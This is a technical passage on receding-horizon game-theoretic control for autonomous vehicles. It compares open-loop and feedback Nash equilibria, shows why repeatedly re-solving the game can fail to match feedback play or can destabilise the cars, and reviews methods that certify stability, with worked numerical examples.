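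In a potential game, the equilibrium conditions are the same as the conditions for minimising a single function, called the potential. Here the potential is the total cost. Patra, Jain and Hota (2026), in *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty*, prove this equivalence for linear motion, convex constraints and quadratic tracking costs. In their setting, the variational equilibrium is the unique minimiser of the total cost.

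This makes the label "non-cooperative" misleading for such a model, because a central planner that cared equally about all the cars would compute exactly the same paths. Patra and colleagues contrast their framework with cooperative control schemes, which converge to a cooperative optimum instead of a game-theoretic equilibrium, but by their own lemma the equilibrium they compute at each step is also a cooperative optimum. The main difference is that the cars in their scheme do not have to reveal their costs or motion models to one another. Treating the problem as a game also shows that no car can gain by departing from the joint plan alone. If such a model predicts traffic well, that does not show that drivers are selfish, because a model of drivers who minimise their total cost makes the same predictions.

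The choice of Lagrange multipliers can still favour one car over another. If the cars' multipliers on a shared constraint differ in fixed proportions, the same derivation leads to a weighted sum of costs, in which a car with a smaller multiplier has a larger weight. On the ramp, where the multipliers are $2a$ and $4b$, the split $a = 2$, $b = 4$ minimises a sum in which the main-lane car's cost counts four times as much as the merging car's. Choosing equal multipliers gives every car's cost equal weight, in whatever units the designer has written the costs.

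A driving game can have a potential even when each car's cost depends on other cars' positions. Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022) show in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* that a potential exists if each car's cost consists of terms for its own motion plus a penalty for each pair of cars that is the same for both cars. They argue that most cost functions in the literature have this form or need only slight revision. If each car also chooses from a finite set of plans, an equilibrium exists, and the cars can find one in a finite number of rounds by taking turns choosing their best response.

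In this case, however, the potential differs from the total cost because it counts each pair's penalty once, while the total counts it twice, once for each car. The gap example has the same structure. Its open-loop equilibrium minimises $x(1)^2 + x(2)^2$ plus all four squared inputs, whereas the total cost contains the error terms twice. Each car ignores how its correction benefits the other, so both correct too little. At the first step, each car corrects by 0.364, compared with 0.414 at the lowest total cost.

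The symmetry is a substantive assumption about drivers. It excludes, for example, a driver who hates being tailgated followed by one who does not mind tailgating. Mohapatra and Reddy note more generally that the conditions for a potential game restrict the strategic situations a model can represent. The equivalence also holds only for open-loop play. The gap game has a potential, but its feedback equilibrium does not minimise it.

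### What solvers can certify

The methods above work best when the set of feasible plans is convex, meaning that any blend of two feasible plans is also feasible. Collision constraints make the set non-convex. A plan in which one car passes ahead of another may be safe, and so may a plan in which it passes behind, but the average of the two can cause a crash. A linear constraint can require a car to stay at least 10 metres behind another, but it cannot require the car to be either at least 10 metres behind or at least 10 metres ahead. Linear-quadratic solvers with linear constraints therefore need the order of the cars to be decided beforehand, as in Rahimi Baghbadorani and Grammatico's intersection, where the cars cross in order of arrival.

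Without convexity, the KKT conditions can hold at points that are not equilibria. Suppose a car's target position is one metre ahead of the centre of a parked car, but its own centre must stay at least four metres from that centre. The best allowed position is four metres directly ahead of the parked car. The KKT conditions hold there, but they also hold four metres directly behind, with a positive multiplier on the constraint. That second point is the farthest from the target on the four-metre circle, so moving along the circle in either direction would bring the car closer to its target. A solver that checks only first-order conditions could accept it.

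Di and Lamperski therefore treat a solution of the variational inequality as a candidate, then check whether each player's sequence is a local minimum of that player's cost. If they all are, the solution is a local equilibrium, in which no car gains from a small change of plan, though one might still gain from a large change, such as going ahead of the other car instead of behind it. Gupta and colleagues note that existing solvers can find at best local equilibria in non-convex zero-sum games without further structure.

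Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues list further problems for general driving costs: an equilibrium may not exist, a search by repeated best responses may not converge, and computation can grow exponentially with the number of cars. A potential function removes the first problem. If each car's cost depends only on its own motion, any plan that minimises the total cost is an equilibrium, even with non-convex constraints, because a car that could lower its own cost by deviating safely would also lower the total. But finding that plan may require comparing the possible crossing orders, and eight cars can pass through one conflict point in 40,320 orders. Open-loop solvers are fast partly because they skip this comparison and return an equilibrium near their initial guess.

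## What changes when the game is solved again at every step

A receding-horizon controller applies only the start of each plan before it solves again. If $u_0^{i*}(x)$ is the first input in car $i$'s equilibrium sequence when the game starts from $x$, the controller in effect follows the rule

$$\kappa^i(x) = u_0^{i*}(x) .$$

Solving the game again at every step gives a rule that maps states to inputs, as a feedback strategy does. The rule needs no explicit formula, because the solver evaluates it only at the states the cars reach. It is well defined only if the solver always returns the same equilibrium for the same state. In general, the rule is neither the original open-loop plan nor a feedback Nash equilibrium.

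### The gap example under re-solving

In the two-step gap game, the open-loop plan was for each car to apply $-4/11$ and then $-1/11$, taking the error from 1 to $3/11$ to $1/11$. Suppose the game still ends after two steps, and the cars solve it again after the first. With one step left, each car removes a third of the error, as in the last step of the feedback calculation. A third of $3/11$ is $1/11$, so each car applies $-1/11$, as planned. The same holds for any open-loop equilibrium when the horizon shrinks and nothing unexpected happens, because a car that could improve the rest of its sequence could already have improved the whole sequence at the start. Game theorists call this weak time consistency.

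A driving controller usually has no fixed end time, and it looks the same number of steps ahead at every solve. With a two-step horizon, the cars at $x(1) = 3/11$ face the original game again, scaled down by $3/11$. Each therefore applies

$$-\tfrac{4}{11} \cdot \tfrac{3}{11} = -\tfrac{12}{121} \approx -0.099$$

instead of the planned $-0.091$. The correction is larger because the new horizon includes the error at step 3, which the old plan ignored. Both cars depart from their plans even though nothing has gone wrong. The re-solved rule is $\kappa(x) = -\tfrac{4}{11}x$, and each step leaves $3/11$ of the error, or 0.273.

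For a longer horizon of $N$ steps, let $g_N$ be the fraction of the current error that each car corrects in its first move, and let $r_N$ be the fraction that remains. A car's first-order condition sets its first input to minus the sum of all the later errors, $x(1) + \dots + x(N)$. The errors after $x(1)$ belong to a game with one step fewer, so they add up to $g_{N-1}x(1)$. Hence $g_N = (1 + g_{N-1})\,r_N$, and since two cars are correcting, $r_N = 1 - 2g_N$. Together these give

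$$r_N = \frac{1}{3 + 2g_{N-1}}, \qquad g_N = \frac{1 - r_N}{2}, \qquad g_0 = 0 .$$

The first three values of $r_N$ are $1/3$, $3/11$ and $11/41$. In the limit, $r(4 - r) = 1$, so $r = 2 - \sqrt{3} \approx 0.268$.

The infinite-horizon feedback equilibrium needs a separate calculation. Let each car use the rule $u_i = -Kx$, so that $r = 1 - 2K$, and let $Px^2$ be its cost from state $x$ onward. The first-order condition and the definition of $P$ are

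$$K = (1 + P)\,r, \qquad P = (1 + P)\,r^2 + K^2 .$$

Eliminating $K$ and $P$ leaves $r^3 - 7r + 2 = 0$, whose only root between $-1$ and $1$ is about 0.289. A controller can also approach this equilibrium by repeatedly solving finite-horizon feedback games. The last column below comes from this method.

| Steps in the horizon | Error left per step, re-solving the open-loop game | Error left per step, re-solving the feedback game |
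|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| 2 | 0.2727 | 0.2903 |
| 3 | 0.2683 | 0.2892 |
| Limit | 0.2679 | 0.2892 |

Extending the horizon from two steps to infinitely many moves the re-solved open-loop policy away from the feedback equilibrium. The longer horizon removes the error from ignoring the distant future, but the policy is still computed as if the other car will not react.

Economists worked on this before driving researchers did. In *Moving Horizon Control in Dynamic Games*, Van den Broek (1999; journal version 2002) studied players who each control a common system with a moving horizon, using the stabilisation of government debt as an example. Varga, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) restate the main theorems in *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control*. The theorems cover unconstrained linear-quadratic games in continuous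 time, in which the players solve again at every instant. The resulting policy is linear in the state, with constant gains. If the gains converge as the horizon grows, and the controlled system is stable in the limit, the limiting policy generates an open-loop equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. The same result appears in the gap example as the value $2 - \sqrt{3}$.

### What re-solving gains after a disturbance

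Suppose the front car slows unexpectedly during the first step, so the error at step 1 is $6/11$ instead of $3/11$. If both cars keep their original plans, they reduce the error by $2/11$ in total, to $4/11$. If they solve the remaining one-step game from the measured error, each applies $-2/11$ and the final error is $2/11$. This lowers each car's cost for the last step from $17/121$ to $8/121$. If they use a fixed two-step horizon instead, they correct slightly more and the final error is $18/121$, about 0.149.

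The advantage of re-solving grows with time. A sequence fixed in advance cannot respond to the disturbance, so the extra $3/11$ remains. Under two-step re-solving, this extra amount shrinks to $3/11$ of its previous size at every step. If every step adds an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the gap grows without limit under fixed sequences but settles at about $1.08\,\sigma^2$ under re-solving.

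Re-solving the open-loop game at every step is preferable to executing a plan computed once because it corrects for disturbances. A feedback equilibrium also corrects for them, so this is not a reason to prefer re-solved open-loop play to feedback play.

### The commitment objection

Each solve assumes that the other cars are committed to their input sequences, but in a receding-horizon game no car is committed, including the one doing the planning.

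In the gap example, car 1 plans as if car 2's second input will be $-1/11$ whatever happens. Car 2 will actually apply $-\tfrac{4}{11}x(1)$, so if car 1 left one more unit of error, car 2 would remove $4/11$ of it. If car 2 always follows the re-solved two-step rule, car 1's best reply is to correct 0.350 of the error at each step instead of 0.364, which lowers its total cost from 0.2232 to 0.2228. The two re-solved rules are therefore not best responses to each other, so they are not a feedback equilibrium. Deviating lowers car 1's cost by only 0.2% here, but I expect the gain to be much larger in a race, where each driver's cost depends heavily on where the rival is.

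Van den Broek's policy is "time consistent" in the specific sense that the input a player applies always equals the first move of the equilibrium that starts from the current state. Any controller that solves the game again at every step and applies the first move has this property, even if the players depart from their earlier plans.

Solving again at every step does not fully answer the objection. A car then has to follow its plan only until the next solve, perhaps a tenth of a second later, and the premise is nearly true over that interval. But the first input is optimal only given what the others do over the rest of the horizon, where the premise fails. In the gap example, 0.091 of the error remains after two steps if the cars carry out both steps of each plan before solving again, and 0.074 remains if they solve at every step. The feedback equilibrium leaves 0.084, so solving at every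 step leaves too little error instead of too much by comparison, and the result is slightly further from the feedback equilibrium.

Faster updates have a similar limitation. In *Non-autonomous Linear Quadratic Non-cooperative Differential Games with Continuous Updating*, Kuchkarov, Petrosian and Li prove that as the interval between updates shrinks to zero, the players' strategies and the resulting path converge to those of a game with continuous updating. A fast controller therefore approximates the solution of that game, but they note that this solution is not a Nash equilibrium in the classical sense.

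A continuous-time version of the gap game shows how far the limit can be from the feedback equilibrium. Let $\dot{x} = u_1 + u_2$, and let car $i$ pay $x^2 + u_i^2$ per unit of time. In an open-loop game with horizon $T$, each car's input at any moment is minus the integral of the error over the rest of the horizon. The planned path then satisfies $\ddot{x} = 2x$ and levels off at the end. If the cars solve again at every instant, the error decays at the rate

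$$\sqrt{2}\,\tanh(\sqrt{2}\,T) .$$

The rate is $2/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.155$ under the infinite-horizon feedback equilibrium. Re-solving the game with a very long horizon gives a rate of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$, which is 22% higher, even though the updates are infinitely frequent.

Kuchkarov and colleagues also justify revising the plan in a different way. They assume that players know the motion equations and payoffs only for the interval from $t$ to $t + T$ and learn more as time passes, so players revise their plans in response to new information. This assumption fits a driver who cannot see past the next bend better than it fits two drivers in steady traffic, where the next few seconds look much like the last few and each driver could foresee that the other will adjust.

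The re-solved policy is best defended as an approximation, useful when it comes close enough to the behaviour a designer wants. The main issue is then the size of the error, which the designer can try to reduce.

### Designing the open-loop game to imitate feedback play

In the continuous gap game, the re-solved rate is 1.155 at a horizon of $T \approx 0.81$. Repeatedly solving open-loop games with that horizon reproduces the infinite-horizon feedback equilibrium exactly. Van den Broek proposed choosing the horizon to reduce the mismatch. Adjusting only the horizon is enough for one state variable and two identical cars, but Varga and colleagues argue that it is too restrictive for larger games.

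They add a terminal cost for each player, $\tfrac{1}{2}x(T)^{\top}Q_{iT}\,x(T)$, and call the result an auxiliary game. The terminal cost does not have to represent anything a player wants. It is a design parameter, and the method tunes it as follows:

1. Choose a horizon $T$ and terminal matrices $Q_{1T}$ and $Q_{2T}$, and solve the open-loop game.
2. Insert the matrices that describe its solution into the coupled Riccati equations of the infinite-horizon feedback game.
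3. Measure by how much the equations fail to hold, and adjust $T$, $Q_{1T}$ and $Q_{2T}$ to make that residual as small as possible.

The search may stop at a local minimum, and a small residual does not guarantee a stable system, so the designer has to check stability afterwards.

The two-step gap game shows why a terminal cost can help. If the final squared error has a weight of about 0.42 instead of 1, each car's first input equals that of the infinite-horizon feedback equilibrium. The lower weight gives each car less reason to correct early, as does the expectation of the other car's help in the feedback game. Only the first input matches, however. The plan has each car correcting 0.229 of the error at the second step, but when the game is solved again, each will correct 0.355. A controller tuned this way may steer its own car well but predict the other car poorly.

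For the case without constraints, Varga and colleagues also bound the distance $e(t)$ between the re-solved path and the feedback equilibrium path. Let $\Delta K_i$ be the difference between player $i$'s gains under the two policies, and let $B_i$ describe how its input moves the state. If both controlled systems are stable, with deviations that shrink at least as fast as $M_R e^{-\lambda_R t}$ under re-solving and $M_F e^{-\lambda_F t}$ under feedback play, then

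$$\lVert e(t) \rVert \le M_R M_F \lVert x_0 \rVert \Big( \sum_i \lVert B_i \Delta K_i \rVert \Big) \frac{e^{-\lambda_F t} - e^{-\lambda_R t}}{\lambda_R - \lambda_F}$$

whenever the two rates differ. The bound starts at zero, rises and dies away. In the continuous gap game with a very long horizon it is exact, and the paths are never further apart than about 7% of the initial error. With more state variables the bound becomes looser, because the norms discard the directions in which the errors point.

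The paper gives two unconstrained examples, neither of them a driving problem. The baseline is van den Broek's method, which tunes only the horizon.

| | Two state variables | Four state variables |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation, horizon tuned only | 0.1397 | 0.0512 |
| Largest deviation, auxiliary game | 0.0100 | 0.0271 |
| Peak of the theoretical bound | 0.0155 | 0.371 |

In the larger example, the deviation accumulated over the path falls by a factor of about seven. In both examples, one player's cost includes a term for the other player's input, which affects the feedback equilibrium but not the open-loop one. The baseline's tuning leaves these terms out, so the examples favour the new method.

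Another difficulty with the bound is that computing $\Delta K_i$ requires the gains of the feedback equilibrium, and a designer who has those gains could use them directly. The method would be most valuable for problems with constraints, where the feedback equilibrium is hard to compute, but the bound does not apply to those problems. In the paper's one constrained example, an oscillator with lower limits on position and velocity, the re-solved policy stays within the limits, while the unconstrained feedback rule breaks them. Varga and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and do not measure how close the path is to a constrained feedback equilibrium.

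### Links between finite and infinite horizons

Benenati and Grammatico use a terminal cost for a different purpose, to make the finite-horizon plan agree with what happens after it ends. With their terminal cost, players who re-solve the game at every step follow the infinite-horizon open-loop equilibrium, even with constraints. In the two-step gap game, the corresponding weight on the final squared error is about 1.37. Each car then corrects 0.366 of the error now, plans to correct 0.366 of what remains at the next step, and does so when the time comes. Without disturbances, no car revises its plan, so the part of the commitment objection about broken plans no longer applies. But each car still ignores how the others would react if it deviated.

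For feedback play, Benenati and Grammatico have a separate design that changes both the prediction model and the terminal cost. It reproduces the infinite-horizon feedback equilibrium, but only without constraints. It also needs that equilibrium as an input, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium*. Their own method avoids this by solving a finite-horizon feedback game with no terminal cost at each step, as in the last column of the earlier table. Players may use different horizons, and under conditions on the model's parameters, the difference between each player's actual cost and its cost in the limiting equilibrium shrinks geometrically as the shortest horizon grows. The players can therefore work out in advance how long a horizon they need. These results again cover linear-quadratic games without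 constraints.

Re-solving feedback games does not always lead to a single equilibrium either. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, treat the backward calculation as a process that updates the cost matrices as the horizon lengthens. They prove that its fixed points are exactly the stationary linear feedback equilibria of the infinite-horizon game, and that it can reach any of them with a suitable terminal cost. In an example with one state variable, two players and three equilibria, they tried a million combinations of terminal costs. The process always converged, but the equilibrium it reached depended on the terminal costs.

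In randomly generated games with more state variables, the process sometimes entered a cycle or never settled. One cycle had five rules that stabilise the system if the players apply them in turn. But a controller with a fixed horizon applies the same rule at every step, and one of the five, used alone, would eventually multiply the state by about 3.2 per step. The random games do not represent traffic, so they give no estimate of how often this would happen on a road.

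### When only some cars can react

Open-loop and feedback games both assume that all the cars have the same information. In traffic, a driver may see one neighbour and miss another. Janani and colleagues give a method for deriving the equilibrium conditions of linear-quadratic games in which each player observes only some of the others, and which ones can change over time. If car 2 observes car 1 but car 1 doesn't observe car 2, car 1 takes car 2's reactions into account, while car 2 treats car 1's later inputs as fixed. Their example has three players in a circle, each observing the next. They also cite earlier work in which the whole game alternates between open-loop and feedback information, including planners for driving around obstacles that block the view.

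The two-step gap game shows what one-sided observation can do. Suppose car 2 observes the error after the first step, car 1 does not, and both know this. Car 2's best second input removes half of any extra error, since car 1 will not respond to it. Car 1 counts on that help, so its first-order condition is

$$u_1(0) = -\big(x(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}x(2)\big), \qquad \text{while} \qquad u_2(0) = -\big(x(1) + x(2)\big) .$$

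As before, $x(2) = x(1)/3$, and the solution is $x(1) = 2/7$. Car 1 corrects 0.333 at the first step and car 2 corrects 0.381. Car 1's cost is 0.211 and car 2's is 0.245, compared with 0.223 each when neither observes the error and 0.229 each when both do. The car that cannot react has the lowest cost because the other car plans on having to make up the difference.

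## Proofs of stability under repeated re-solving

In traffic, a stable controller makes errors in spacing and speed die out. The target might be a line of cars that all travel at 25 metres per second with 30 metres between them. Asymptotic stability means that cars starting close enough to this arrangement stay close to it and converge to it. The cars may still collide on the way. A braking disturbance may also grow as it passes back along the line before it fades, which traffic engineers study separately as string stability.

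In the gap example, re-solving reduced the error at every step. In other games, the resulting controller drives the cars away from their target, even though the equilibrium is unique and easy to compute.

### Why the proof for one controller fails

The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. For a single controller that minimises a cost over a finite horizon, the optimal cost $V_N(x)$ can usually play this role. The proof has four steps:

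1. Solve the problem at the state $x$ and apply the first input, which costs $\ell(x, u_0)$.
2. At the next state, build a candidate plan from the rest of the old plan and one extra step at the end.
3. Choose a terminal cost or constraint under which the extra step adds nothing on balance. The candidate then costs at most $V_N(x) - \ell(x, u_0)$.
4. Solve again. The new optimal plan costs no more than the candidate, so $V_N$ has fallen.

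In a game, the fourth step fails. Each car finds its best sequence against the others' new sequences, and the others' changes may leave it worse off than the candidate would have. The total cost can also rise, because no car minimises it. Tatarenko and Bemporad (2026) write in *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* that the single-cost argument fails "beyond potential games". In a potential game, one common function, the potential, stands in for all the costs. But a potential is not enough on its own, as a small example shows.

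### Two cars that push each other off target

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be two cars' deviations from a common target speed. Without any control, each deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its value per step, so

$$v_i^+ = 0.9\,v_i + u_i .$$

Each car looks one step ahead and minimises

$$(v_i^+ - c\,v_j^+)^2 + u_i^2$$

with $c = 1.2$. If the other car is about to be 1 metre per second over the target, this driver would like to be 1.2 over.

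Setting the derivative to zero gives $u_i = -(v_i^+ - c\,v_j^+)$. Substituting this into the motion equation gives

$$2v_i^+ - c\,v_j^+ = 0.9\,v_i .$$

If both cars start with the same deviation $v$, they keep equal deviations, and

$$v^+ = \frac{0.9}{2 - c}\,v .$$

For $c = 1.2$ the factor is $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$, so the deviations more than triple in ten steps. With no control, they would shrink to about a third over the same period. For $c = 0.9$ the factor is $0.9/1.1$, about 0.82, and the deviations shrink toward zero. The threshold is $c = 1.1$, where the factor equals one.

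The game itself is well behaved. The derivatives of the two cars' marginal costs form the matrix

$$2\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -c \\ -c & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $4 - 2c$ and $4 + 2c$. The game is therefore strongly monotone, with a unique equilibrium, for any $c$ between 0 and 2. For $c$ between 1.1 and 2, re-solving is unstable all the same. Strong monotonicity concerns how the cars' inputs affect one another's costs within one solve, and stability concerns how the state changes from one solve to the next.

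The fourth step fails in this example. When both deviations equal 1, each car's cost is 0.101 at the equilibrium, but it would be 0.032 if neither car did anything. Doing nothing is not an equilibrium, because either car could lower its own cost further by speeding up a little.

This game has a potential, since the matrix is symmetric. The potential is

$$(v_1^+)^2 + (v_2^+)^2 - 2c\,v_1^+ v_2^+ + u_1^2 + u_2^2 ,$$

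and the equilibrium minimises it. For equal deviations its first three terms come to $2(1-c)(v^+)^2$, which is negative when $c > 1$. The common function then rewards the cars for moving away from the target together. For the single-controller proof to carry over, a game needs a potential that also penalises every departure from the target.

A longer horizon makes matters worse when $c$ is above 1:

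| Ratio $c$ | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.818 | 0.767 | 0.738 |
| 1.05 | 0.947 | 0.992 | 1.038 |
| 1.2 | 1.125 | 1.506 | 3.538 |

Each entry is the factor by which equal deviations change per step, and the game is strongly monotone in all nine cases. With $c = 1.05$, extending the horizon from two steps to three makes a stable pair of cars unstable, although engineers who work with single controllers usually expect a longer horizon to improve stability.

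Limits on the inputs would stop the growth without removing its cause. If neither car can change its speed by more than 0.1 per step, equal positive deviations settle at 1 and stay there. Both cars then hold a constant speed error, and each would choose a larger one without the limit.

Repeated re-solving can also cause instability in less artificial models. In *Stability Certificates for Receding Horizon Games*, Hall, Liao-McPherson and colleagues (2024) simulated two agents with separate, stable dynamics and costs linked only through their inputs. With a ten-step horizon and heavy weights on some of the state errors, the agents destabilised each other, and longer horizons did not restore stability. Benenati and Grammatico cite earlier work on four linked power generators, where a controller equivalent to re-solving the open-loop game without a terminal cost was unstable.

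### A terminal cost from an enlarged regulator

Benenati and Grammatico avoid the fourth step by using a terminal cost under which no car revises its plan, as in the gap example. Each car's cost therefore falls by exactly the cost of the step it just took. The sum of the cars' costs, plus a correction for states that no car's cost penalises directly, is a Lyapunov function.

The difficulty is to find the right terminal cost. Suppose that without constraints the long-run open-loop equilibrium moves the state by $x^+ = \bar{A}x$, with each car $j$ applying $K_j x$. Car $i$ regards the other cars' inputs as fixed sequences, but these sequences follow a simple pattern. They are $K_j y$, where $y$ is the state the cars would be in if everyone, including car $i$, kept to the equilibrium. Car $i$ can therefore plan with both states side by side:

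$$\begin{pmatrix} x^+ \\ y^+ \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A & \sum_{j \neq i} B_j K_j \\ 0 & \bar{A} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} B_i \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} u_i .$$

This enlarged system has only one decision-maker, so the textbook regulator applies. Its optimal cost is a quadratic function $V_i(x, y)$, which gives car $i$'s cost from the end of the horizon onward, even if car $i$'s own deviation has made $x$ differ from $y$. Benenati and Grammatico use $V_i$ as the terminal cost, with $x$ as the final state under the plan car $i$ is considering and $y$ as the final state under the joint plan.

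As a side effect, car $i$'s finite-horizon problem now depends on its own equilibrium plan as well as on the others' plans. A variational inequality can still express the problem, but in general that inequality is not the equilibrium condition of any ordinary finite-horizon game.

The guarantee holds for starting states from which the plan ends in a region where the long-run rule respects all the constraints. It also requires that each player acting alone can stabilise the system and that a stable long-run equilibrium exists. If the problem has several solutions, the players must keep choosing the one that continues the old plan, which they can do in practice by starting the solver from that plan.

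The existence assumption rules out the two cars that push each other off target. Under an infinite horizon, equal deviations would have to change by a factor $r$ that satisfies

$$0.9\,r^2 - (2.81 - c)\,r + 0.9 = 0 .$$

The two roots multiply to one. If $c$ is below 1.01, they are real and exactly one of them is smaller than one, which gives a stable plan. At $c = 0.9$, the smaller root is 0.706. At $c = 1.2$, both roots are complex with magnitude one, so no plan of this kind decays and the terminal cost does not exist. The method preserves the stability of a long-run equilibrium but cannot create it. The generators also fail this assumption, so Benenati and Grammatico could test only their feedback design on them.

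#### The platoon

The driving example is a platoon, a line of cars following a leader, in which each follower's desired distance grows with its own speed. A follower's state is its spacing error and speed difference. The cars re-solve the game every 0.1 seconds with a horizon of ten steps, or one second, subject to limits on distances, speeds and accelerations.

This platoon violates the assumption that each player alone can stabilise the system, since the last car cannot correct the gap between the first two. Benenati and Grammatico therefore gave every car a simple local feedback controller that acts on its own errors, and used the game to compute corrections to it. In the simulation they show, the cars reached their desired speeds and spacing and stayed within all the limits.

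The proof did not cover the cars for the first 11.7 seconds, which is long enough to complete most motorway merges. Until then, the planned final state was outside the region where the long-run rule is safe. The controller still worked during that time, so the theorem covers only some of the starting states from which the controller works. Benenati and Grammatico could not compute the full set accurately in advance.

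They also perturbed the terminal cost at random, with 100 runs at each noise level. When the variance of the noise was 1% of the largest entry in the cost matrices, the path changed by about 2%. Larger errors changed it much more, but the platoon remained stable in every test. Rahimi Baghbadorani and Grammatico's controllers for platoons and intersections also use a terminal cost from the same enlarged equations.

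### Certificates for systems that are already stable

Hall and colleagues leave the game unchanged and ask whether its equilibrium can destabilize a system that is stable without control. Their method does not require any cost to decrease. It covers linear dynamics, strongly monotone games and convex input constraints.

They split the controlled system into two parts connected in a loop. One part is the linear motion. The other is the map $\phi$ that turns the current state's contribution to the marginal costs into equilibrium inputs. In a strongly monotone game with constant $\mu$, this map cannot be too steep. If its argument changes by $\Delta z$ and its output by $\Delta\phi$, then

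$$\lVert \Delta\phi \rVert \le \tfrac{1}{\mu}\lVert \Delta z \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad \langle \Delta z, \Delta\phi \rangle \ge \mu \lVert \Delta\phi \rVert^2 .$$

The certificate is a matrix $P$ for which $(x - \bar{x})^\top P (x - \bar{x})$ decreases at every step for any map with these two properties in the loop. Finding $P$ means solving a linear matrix inequality, a convex problem that standard software can handle. If a solution exists, the cars converge to an equilibrium state $\bar{x}$ from any initial state. The test does not determine where $\bar{x}$ is, but in simulations $\bar{x}$ was close to the equilibrium of the corresponding steady-state game.

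Because $P$ has to work for every such map, the test rejects some stable systems. In the speed example, with limits on the inputs, a certificate exists for $c = 0.9$. The cars are stable up to $c = 1.1$, but no certificate can exist above about 1.04, because another map with the same $\mu$ could make deviations of opposite sign overshoot and grow. Hall and colleagues likewise found stable simulations that failed the test, including some in which the game was not even monotone.

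Based on the inequality, they recommend putting less weight on state errors and making each agent's own motion more stable. In their two-agent example, cutting the largest weights from 20 to 1 restored stability. Reducing the weight also works for the two cars. If the term $(v_i^+ - 1.2\,v_j^+)^2$ has weight $w$, equal deviations change by a factor of $0.9/(1 - 0.2w)$, so the cars are stable for any weight below one half.

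Hall and colleagues' main application is a game in which three households charge batteries from a shared grid connection. When agents have separate dynamics, as batteries and cars do, each agent can check a smaller inequality, provided it knows $\mu$. The households satisfied these inequalities, and their batteries returned to a steady charge after electricity demand doubled for four hours.

### Plans that must end at the target

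Another way to obtain a falling cost is to express the game as a single minimisation. Hante, Schmidt and Topalovic, in *Stabilizing GNEP-Based Model Predictive Control*, start from the Nikaido–Isoda function (GNEP stands for generalized Nash equilibrium problem):

$$\Psi(U, W) = \sum_i \Big[ J^i(U^i, U^{-i}) - J^i(W^i, U^{-i}) \Big] .$$

The Nikaido–Isoda function adds up how much each player would reduce its own objective by switching from $U^i$ to $W^i$ while the others kept to $U$. A joint plan $U$ is a variational equilibrium if the largest possible total reduction is zero. The players can therefore find one by choosing $U$ to minimise this largest total.

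The minimum is zero at every state where an equilibrium exists, so it cannot serve as a Lyapunov function, although it looks like a natural candidate. In the speed example, if both cars start with a deviation of 1 and do nothing, each could lower its cost by 0.016 by changing its own plan. At the equilibrium, neither car can lower its cost this way, and the same is true at the next state, even though the deviations have grown. The function measures only whether players can improve their plans and does not measure distance from the target.

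Hante and colleagues restore that information by discounting the second term:

$$\Psi_\alpha(U, W) = \sum_i \Big[ J^i(U^i, U^{-i}) - (1 - \alpha)\,J^i(W^i, U^{-i}) \Big], \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1 .$$

They call the resulting problem an $\alpha$-quasi GNEP. It is the original game at $\alpha = 0$ and the minimisation of total cost at $\alpha = 1$. They also require every plan to end exactly at the target, where all costs must be zero. The optimal value then lies between $\alpha$ times the lowest total cost and the lowest total cost, and it falls at each step by at least $\alpha$ times the players' total cost at that step. Under mild conditions on the costs, this makes the controller asymptotically stable.

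The solution of the modified problem only approximates an equilibrium, and the approximation improves as $\alpha$ approaches zero. For the original game, Hante and colleagues have to assume that the equilibrium ends at the target even though nothing forces a deviating player to end there. Drivers' costs rarely lead to such an equilibrium. In the speed example with $c = 0$, where each car tries to keep its deviation and effort small, a car that starts with a deviation of 1 ends with a deviation of 0.45, because reducing it to zero is not worth the effort. Hante and colleagues prove that the equilibrium ends at the target for a class of games in which the players have no cost for effort.

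In the first simulation, a linear system with two players, the candidate Lyapunov function rose and fell at first, then declined steadily once the state was close enough to the target for equilibrium plans to end there. The second simulation used two inverted pendulums joined by a spring, linearised around the upright position. The modified controller stabilised them with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a horizon of 20 steps. Re-solving the original game over five steps, without the end constraint, also stabilised them, with oscillations that slowly shrank. The theory does not cover that case, so the end constraint may be more useful for the proof than for the controller.

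### Long horizons without terminal terms

Terminal costs and end constraints change the intended game. Hall, Dörfler and Faulwasser (2026), in *Towards Closed-loop Stability of Nonlinear Receding Horizon Games*, use neither, and they allow nonlinear dynamics, general costs and constraints on both states and inputs. Their analysis depends on the turnpike property. Over a long horizon, equilibrium plans from different starting states quickly approach the same steady state, stay near it for most of the horizon, and leave only near the end. Economists named this property after the fast road that a driver takes for most of a long trip, even if it is not on the direct route.

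To obtain this property, they assume strict dissipativity. Let $\ell$ be the players' total cost per step and $(x_s, u_s)$ the steady state and its inputs. There must be a storage function $\Lambda$ for which

$$\Lambda(x^+) - \Lambda(x) \le \ell(x, u) - \ell(x_s, u_s) - \alpha_\ell(\lVert (x, u) - (x_s, u_s) \rVert)$$

along every equilibrium plan, where $\alpha_\ell$ is an increasing function that starts at zero. Storage can make up for a low cost away from the steady state only for a limited time, so the players cannot do better by staying away indefinitely.

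The candidate Lyapunov function is $W(x) = V_N^*(x) + \Lambda(x)$, where $V_N^*$ is the total cost at the equilibrium. As in the standard proof, a candidate plan follows the old one until it is near the steady state, where there is room to insert an extra step. The comparison with the new equilibrium fails as before, because the equilibrium may cost more than the candidate. Hall and colleagues limit the damage by assuming a bounded price of anarchy, so that the equilibrium's total cost exceeds the lowest possible total by at most some $\bar{P}$. The result is

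$$W(x^+) - W(x) \le -\alpha_\ell(\lVert x - x_s \rVert) + \bar{P} + \delta ,$$

where a long enough horizon makes $\delta$ small.

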